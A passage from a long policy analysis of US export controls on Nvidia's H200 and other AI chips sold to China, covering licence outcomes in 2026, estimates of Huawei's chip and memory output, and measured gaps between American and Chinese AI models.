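A court can rule on these questions only if someone with standing, the legal right to sue, brings a case. Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff, but they have little reason to challenge it, because the government could refuse their licences if it lost. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that the government could not demand payment for a licence. They asked only to see company records, not for the court to strike down the arrangement.

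Congress could still clarify what the two statutes allow, or take over the decision itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do the latter by requiring a joint resolution for such licences. But Congress could not authorise a tariff that the Export Clause forbids.

### Licences in May, deliveries in August

US permission to sell the H200 did not lead to immediate sales. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said China was "rejecting" the chip. The US government granted licences in May, four months after the rule. Nvidia complained that the licences attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

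By mid-July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Nvidia's accounts show that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. Nvidia (2026) reported total revenue of $96.2 billion for that quarter, so those sales came to less than $1 billion.

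By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It had been blocking imports of the H200, and in August it began to allow some under its own case-by-case import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The chip now needed permission from both governments. Washington wanted to limit how much computing power China gained, while Beijing wanted to limit its companies' dependence on Nvidia.

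The American licences allowed far more chips than China received. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China, and that Hong Kong could not power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so one company's full allowance would need up to 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment.

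Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China after the first deliveries, Stan (2026) reported at the end of August in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. The company told investors to expect about $108 billion in total revenue for the quarter from August to October, without any sales of AI chips to China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in that quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, fewer than the reported allowance for a single company. China accounted for about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In the 2025 quarter when the government banned the H20, that chip alone brought in about 10 percent of Nvidia's total revenue.

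### The summits of September and November

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, while the H200s were arriving in China. Senate Democrats used the state visit to attack the policy. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said Trump was the first president to negotiate away export controls to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks that included technology executives. A White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad and that Trump's export controls were the most rigorous in modern history, Roll Call reported.

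Neither the September visit nor the November meeting in Shenzhen settled the dispute over AI chips. The extended truce does not commit Washington to sell H200s or Beijing to accept them.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had helped to arrange the H200 sales with Trump. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after the disclosure of personal behaviour that the board called inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026) reports that this was an affair with a Chinese businesswoman, and that American intelligence agencies are investigating her ties to the Chinese government. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. *Interim CEO Colette Kress and chairman Harvey Jones try to reassure Nvidia* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the board also set up a committee of independent directors and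 outside advisers to oversee national security and export controls.

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. The company still had American approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The Commerce Department had released its rule on rented computing power the day before, but it concerned data centres outside China and did not withdraw the H200 export policy.

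Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's own decision to give up a market that Huang had defended for years, but also reports that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told the outlet's source that Beijing preferred to build demand for Chinese chips. If so, Nvidia gave up fewer sales than its licences allowed. It also had little financial reason to keep trying, because customers elsewhere were waiting for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

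Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027, again assuming no AI chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company made the same assumption for the previous quarter and then sold $2.4 billion worth, so the forecast alone does not rule out more sales. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence against them. Nvidia can still apply for H200 licences under the January rule, while Blackwell chips for China remain under a presumption of denial.

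## The case for selling more, and the evidence on Chinese substitutes

Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to China for now, but the argument over whether it should sell there continues because Congress could close the market by law and the January truce talks could open it further. Those who want to sell more, mainly chip companies and Trump administration officials, argue that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while bans give Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. They also argue that lost sales leave American companies less money for research, and that the controls strain alliances and invite retaliation.

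McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the administration approved H200 sales to China partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a real competitor. He thinks the concern is mistaken.

### Software and dependence

The dependence argument, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick used to defend the H20 sales in 2025, rests on Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to work with, and a company that switches to it has to rewrite and retest much of its code.

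A switch to Huawei's Ascend chips also helps Huawei. AI companies that push a chip to its limits find faults that its maker missed, and the maker then fixes the software and improves the next chip. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to this feedback from the leading AI companies. Chinese companies that switch could help improve Huawei's CANN software in the same way.

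DeepSeek's experience supports both halves of the argument. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By 2026 it was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Huawei has published the source code for many parts of CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, and gave its Ascend 950 hardware support for CUDA's style of programming. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA and reports that Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

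It is less clear what the United States gains from this dependence. An Nvidia chip, unlike an ASML machine, keeps working without its maker's help. Cutting off sales would stop a Chinese company from expanding, but the company would keep all the computing power it had already bought.

Beijing has also turned American chips away. In early 2026 it was telling companies to avoid them "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. McGuire had argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. He reasoned that China was so short of chips that it would refuse them only to get better ones, unless its leaders did not understand how severe the shortage was.

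Later events only partly fit this. Washington offered a better chip, the H200, and Beijing still blocked it for months. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, but it may also be accepting a shortage now to gain independence later, a possibility McGuire does not consider. Either way, sales have been too small to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. The Nvidia chips China already owns probably do more to keep them there.

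### Did the bans create Huawei's market?

The CSIS study of localisation, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, makes the best case that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy them, and the companies mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since any that relied on American chips might lose its supply. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving "a goal that decades of promotional measures" could not.

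CSIS cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would supply 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. At least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huawei based this on its own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

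Market share is a poor measure of how many chips China can make, though. If Chinese companies sell 500,000 chips in a year and foreign ones sell 1.5 million, the Chinese share is 25 percent. If a ban then cuts foreign sales to 500,000, the Chinese share rises to 50 percent even though Chinese companies sell the same number of chips.

The standard reply is that Beijing was already doing all it could to become self-sufficient in chips before the controls. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* traces that drive to the mid-2010s. In 2014 the central government set up a $21 billion chip fund, and in 2015 it published targets for replacing imports as part of its Made in China 2025 plan. After the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, a newspaper run by the science ministry listed 35 technologies for which China depended dangerously on foreigners, seven of them directly related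 to chips. The government added $35 billion to the fund in 2019, and in 2020 told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

The two CSIS studies conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what the Chinese government wanted and the other about what Chinese companies bought. A government can want self-sufficiency for years while its companies keep ordering from Nvidia, and the controls plausibly changed the companies' behaviour much more than the government's.

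The reply is also weakened by the fact that the ZTE ban was itself an American export control. The drive intensified in 2018, so the October 2022 rules did not start it, but export controls may still have contributed. The timing also suggests that relaxing the 2022 limits would not restore China's trust. Chinese leaders had decided before those limits existed that the United States could cut them off at any time, and the reversals over the H20 in 2025 can only have confirmed that view.

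### How many chips Huawei makes

A protected market would help Huawei most if the company had too few customers, but in September 2026 Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire added a deliberately aggressive scenario of 800,000, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its central estimate for that year.

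Much of the uncertainty comes from foreign parts. TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through a Chinese front company, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimates that together they have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s. Epoch estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, which have two. Those chips needed about 1.5 million dies, all of which TSMC could have supplied. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how many AI chips SMIC can make.

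For 2026, Epoch worked out how many chips Huawei's memory would allow. It began with the 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, at 16 gigabytes each, that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls. It assumed that 80 percent went to Huawei and that 20 percent of the chips failed during final assembly:

- Huawei's share of the stockpile: 13 million × 16 × 0.8 = 166 million gigabytes
- memory used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
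- chips that the remaining 45 million gigabytes could supply: 45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 = about 280,000

Epoch raised this to 430,000 because it thinks that smuggled memory had spared some of the stockpile in 2025. It then added the chips that use other kinds of memory:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
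| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1.5 million | |

Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year. Nvidia's chips are also faster, so the difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share reaches only 6 percent.

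The estimate for the 950DT may be too high. A broker's note published at the end of November on the Chinese financial site 中财网, *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), forecast volume supply only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it calls its own. If Huawei made no 950DTs in 2026, its total would fall to about 1.2 million chips and its computing power to about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

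### Memory, yield and factories

Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese substitutes. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, sold in China for several hundred dollars a unit in late 2025 and for about $4,000 a year later. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, and told some that the chip will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If so, the most advanced Chinese substitute for an American chip would depend on parts that China cannot legally buy.

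Low yield at the factory has shaped the chips as well. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example that Epoch uses, 70 percent of dies work if each measures 137 square millimetres. At the same rate of defects, larger dies do much worse:

665 square millimetres: 0.70^(665 ÷ 137) = 18 percent work

400 square millimetres: 0.70^(400 ÷ 137) = 35 percent work

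These are roughly the die sizes of the 910C and the 950. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but the example shows why Huawei made the dies smaller as it moved production from TSMC to SMIC. The smaller dies reduced computing power, and on paper the 950 is slower than the 910C.

Epoch calculates that if Huawei had used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have had nearly 200 times as much total computing power, with 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. It expects the overall lead to fall to about 100 times in 2028. China would have far more memory by then, which would cut Nvidia's memory lead to 11 times, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times because SMIC cannot match TSMC's processes.

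The forecast assumes that ChangXin Memory Technologies expands its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch also tried a more optimistic scenario, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on what share of the memory stacks work, and the first large production runs have barely begun.

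### How good the newest chips are

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A chatbot first processes the user's whole question at once, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory traffic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory. The 950PR has slow memory and is meant for the first stage, while the 950DT has HBM and is better at the second stage and at training.

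The table compares these chips on the two measures in the January 2026 rule, total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (planned) | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

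Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth that of the B300, a recent Blackwell chip. The B300's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, so its lead is smaller for customers who need higher precision. Nvidia's Rubin generation, which is now shipping, is faster still. TSMC packs about 224 million transistors into each square millimetre of a Rubin chip, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production.

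Huawei does better on memory and price. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly runs finished models would therefore lose much less by choosing Huawei than one that trains models, provided the software worked equally well. These comparisons rely on the chips' specifications, which can mislead. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that.

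Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual rack. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, CloudMatrix needs about four times as much power as a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to do the same work. China has plenty of cheap electricity, so the extra power use matters less there than in the United States or Europe. Huawei's next system will link 8,192 chips, but distant chips will have to share connections. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this slows them down.

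The 960DT would be a bigger step. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT's release forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The chip would have about the H200's computing power and twice its memory bandwidth. If it arrives on time and in quantity, an export policy that allows nothing better than the H200 will offer Chinese buyers little that Huawei cannot match. But Huawei has not yet delivered the chip, and its source of memory is in doubt.

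Huawei's chips are good enough for some work and getting better, but they are far from plentiful by the Export Control Reform Act's test for foreign substitutes. The shortage also limits Huawei's threat to Nvidia abroad, because each chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

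### Do Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's or add to them?

As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to ByteDance adds to China's supply without taking a sale from Huawei. McGuire concluded that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, that would be more than three times what Huawei made in 2026. Actual sales were much smaller, perhaps 80,000 chips between August and October.

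Supporters of sales can answer that chip companies use money from current orders to build new factories. Memory companies also expand when they expect customers, so large sales of H200s might make Huawei's suppliers more cautious about expanding. This is possible, but the Chinese government already pays for much of the expansion and can order companies to buy Chinese chips. In 2024 it reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

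The argument should become stronger as the memory shortage eases. Once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, each Nvidia chip sold in China may displace a Huawei chip. But Huawei's chips will also be better by then, so Nvidia would have to offer something much more powerful than the H200 to win orders, and each sale would give China more computing power.

The United States could sell finished chips while continuing to restrict HBM, chipmaking equipment and access to TSMC. This would take customers from Huawei without helping it make more chips. It is the most coherent version of the case for selling, but China would gain computing power in the meantime, so the choice depends on how dangerous that power would be.

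### Lost sales and research budgets

Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. The Wire China (2023) reported that a Commerce Department letter in August 2022 stopped sales of the A100 and put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter, and that Nvidia's shares fell 6 percent. Nvidia warned at the time that the restriction could slow its work on the H100.

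The next table counts the AI chips that Nvidia has sold to China under the changing rules since the H20 ban. It excludes gaming chips and other products.

| Quarter | Nvidia's total revenue | AI chip sales to China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion (H20) | 10 percent |
| August to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | about $50 million (H20) | 0.1 percent |
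| May to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | less than $1 billion (H200) | less than 1 percent |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (Hopper) | 2 percent |

Nvidia does not need Chinese revenue to pay its engineers. The company doubled in size while its sales to China almost disappeared. Its operating expenses, which include all its research and development, rose 57 percent in a year to $9.2 billion in the latest quarter. In the same quarter, it gave shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses.

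The loss could still be large. If China had kept a 20 percent share, it would have brought in $23 billion in the latest quarter. But Nvidia could not have earned all of this on top of its other sales, because it has struggled to make enough chips for its American customers. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia sold many of the chips that did not go to China to other customers, with the exception of the H20, which it had designed mainly for China.

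The AI boom began within weeks of the first rules and would have hidden almost any loss, so Nvidia's growth does not prove that the controls cost nothing. Other companies have had less to cushion them, especially the toolmakers, which depend on China for a much larger share of their revenue. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, but by significantly less than they would have if Chinese factories were not designing American tools out of their production lines. The toolmakers have an interest in looser rules. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, lists compliance costs and possible losses of market share among the costs of the controls, but does not quantify either.

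### Allies and retaliation

In September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips. According to Roll Call, they argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology did harm, because foreign customers would stop trusting it.

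Customers have shown little sign of losing trust so far. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the American Action Forum, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the following year. But customers may be buying because they have no alternative. If so, the loss of trust would show only once Huawei could supply them.

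Allies have real complaints, mostly about rules other than the limits on Nvidia's sales to China. European governments objected to limits on their own chip imports, and the Dutch object to American control over what ASML sells. Letting Nvidia sell more to China would settle neither complaint. It might make the Dutch harder to persuade, since Washington would be asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while Nvidia regained its own.

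The evidence on retaliation is stronger. China answered the first rules with a complaint at the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron, and its restrictions on rare earths later won concessions. But China had begun building this leverage before those rules. In April 2020 President Xi told a Communist Party commission that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. Selling China more chips might give Beijing fewer reasons to restrict its exports, but Beijing would still be able to do so.

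### How much Chinese progress did the controls cause?

The Chinese government increased its chip subsidies from 2019, the United States cut off Huawei in 2020 and the whole country in 2022, and demand for AI chips then rose sharply worldwide. Chinese companies would probably have made more AI chips after 2022 under any American policy, and no comparable country had the subsidies and the boom without the controls.

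Comparisons of China's chip output before and after the controls can mislead. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls, but the October rules were in force for less than three months of that year, so something else must explain most of the fall. China also aimed to supply 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025 and reached about 30 percent, but that shortfall doesn't show whether the controls sped up or slowed its progress. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028.

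The limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers and feedback on its software, but the limits on TSMC, HBM and equipment took away the suppliers it needed to serve those customers. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these supply limits. Without them, TSMC could make Huawei's chips with the processes that Nvidia uses. There is fairly good evidence that bans on chip sales helped Huawei find buyers. It is unknown how many more chips Huawei has made as a result, but the number is probably small while memory remains the main limit.

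## The case for tighter limits, and the evidence on Chinese AI

The controls leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, as long as Huawei cannot make up for the chips that Washington withholds. Supporters of tighter limits argue that more computing power produces better AI, that China cannot make enough AI chips of its own, and that refusing to sell it more therefore gives the United States a lead. They give different reasons why that lead is worth having.

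Republican committee chairs in the House mostly talk about military strength. In December 2025, several of them backed a bill to let Congress review chip exports. Keith Self said that the chips that train leading models can also run military targeting, mass surveillance and cyber operations. Rick Crawford, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren have also attacked the H200 sales, and the American Action Forum describes support for the main chip bills as broad and bipartisan. AI companies are less united. Anthropic's Dario Amodei praised the AI Diffusion rule's approach, while OpenAI and Google belong to an industry group that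 opposed mandatory location tracking.

McGuire argues that computing power is the only advantage the United States has left in AI, because China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives more weight to the ties between China's AI companies and its military. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, adds the commercial argument that a country with more chips can support more AI companies and serve more customers. IFP also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, which could turn a lead in chips into a lead in discoveries.

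### Does more computing power make better AI?

McGuire reports that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Companies would be unlikely to pay for this if they gained nothing from it. But Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much other factors matter too.

Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another large Chinese model:

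6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham's own estimate is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are below the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 in 2024, although K3 is a far better model. If the guess about the text is roughly right, the improvement came from better methods rather than a bigger training run.

But Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. Engineers use the rest to test designs, train smaller versions and refine the finished model. Speed matters a great deal for these experiments, because faster chips let a laboratory try more ideas in the same time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run the size of K3's, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five.

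### How much computing power each country has

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to figures published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The shares are based on where chips are located, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents does not count toward China's share.

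ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
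| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Without rented chips, the share falls to 9 percent, close to Epoch's figure for China. A second ChinaTalk researcher worked from the computing power Chinese models need instead of from chip sales, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but rented and smuggled chips are the two largest unknowns, and ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if its number were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

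Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the true number was near 4 million, these three American companies had more computing power than all companies in China combined. American computing power is also more concentrated. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

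### What H200 sales would add

Estimates of what China would gain from H200 sales also show what a ban would deny it. The January 2026 rule caps exports of each chip at half of what American customers have bought, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) worked out how many chips that allows:

- H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025: about 2 million
- American customers' share, at 85 percent: 1.7 million
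- half of that: 850,000
- the same calculation for AMD's MI325X, in H200-equivalents: 97,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 41,000
- total: about 890,000

The first figure is the least certain. CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, and judged from the H200's release date that 2 million of them were H200s. The 85 percent came from early 2025 data on the locations of the world's AI supercomputers. By Epoch's newer figures, the United States has 72 percent of the world total, and all countries outside China together have 90 percent. That makes the US share outside China 80 percent instead of 85, which lowers the total to about 840,000.

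CNAS compared its result with Chinese production in 2026, which it estimated at 390,000 H200-equivalents by averaging two outside forecasts. On those figures, sales up to the cap would more than triple China's new supply. But Epoch AI later put Huawei's production alone at 880,000, more than twice CNAS's figure for the whole country. Adding 840,000 imported chips to that would roughly double the supply, and counting China's other chipmakers would make the proportional increase smaller still.

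The same correction applies to other estimates. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that sales at the cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its 2026 baseline. Adding 890,000 chips can do that only if the baseline is below about 356,000. IFP estimated that the rule could allow a million chips, four times China's output, which implies a baseline of 250,000.

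The United States would keep a large lead even if H200 sales doubled China's new supply of computing power. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will have about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. If China also bought 840,000 H200s, Nvidia's output would still be about 13 times China's new supply. IFP's more alarming estimates date from before the cap existed and assumed unlimited sales. Under that assumption, IFP expected the American advantage in chips made in 2026, otherwise 21 to 49 times, to shrink to less than seven times, and in the worst case to almost nothing.

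National totals don't show what one company could do with a large share of the chips. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. Although the H200 is an older chip, IFP estimated that a Chinese company could use it to match an American training cluster by spending about 50 percent more. But the US government reportedly licensed no more than 100,000 chips per company.

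The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position when President Trump announced the sales. It warned that millions of H200s could upend the AI race, but thought limited shipments might win Nvidia customers without giving up America's overall advantage. Shipments so far have been closer to the limited case. If China received about 80,000 H200s between August and October, that was a tenth of the cap.

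### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and every leading model on it from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI differed in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index found in April that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. The same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according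 to CAISI evaluation*.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one comparison of coding for websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a broader ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and probably six.

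Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions are online. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open. The open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. A claim that China has caught up is therefore more credible if it is based on questions the developer could not have seen.

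K3 also did worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found it significantly below the latest leading models. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI similarly found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

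The trend may since have reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned at the end of November that the gap could reach nine months. Most estimates for 2026 lie between four and nine months, though K3's admirers put the gap at less than four.

The gap in hardware is much longer. By Epoch's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. CNAS estimates that American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year, and at that rate the United States passed China's present total nearly two years ago. The comparison is crude, since no laboratory uses a whole country's chips, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up for more than half of their hardware disadvantage in other ways.

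### What Chinese companies report

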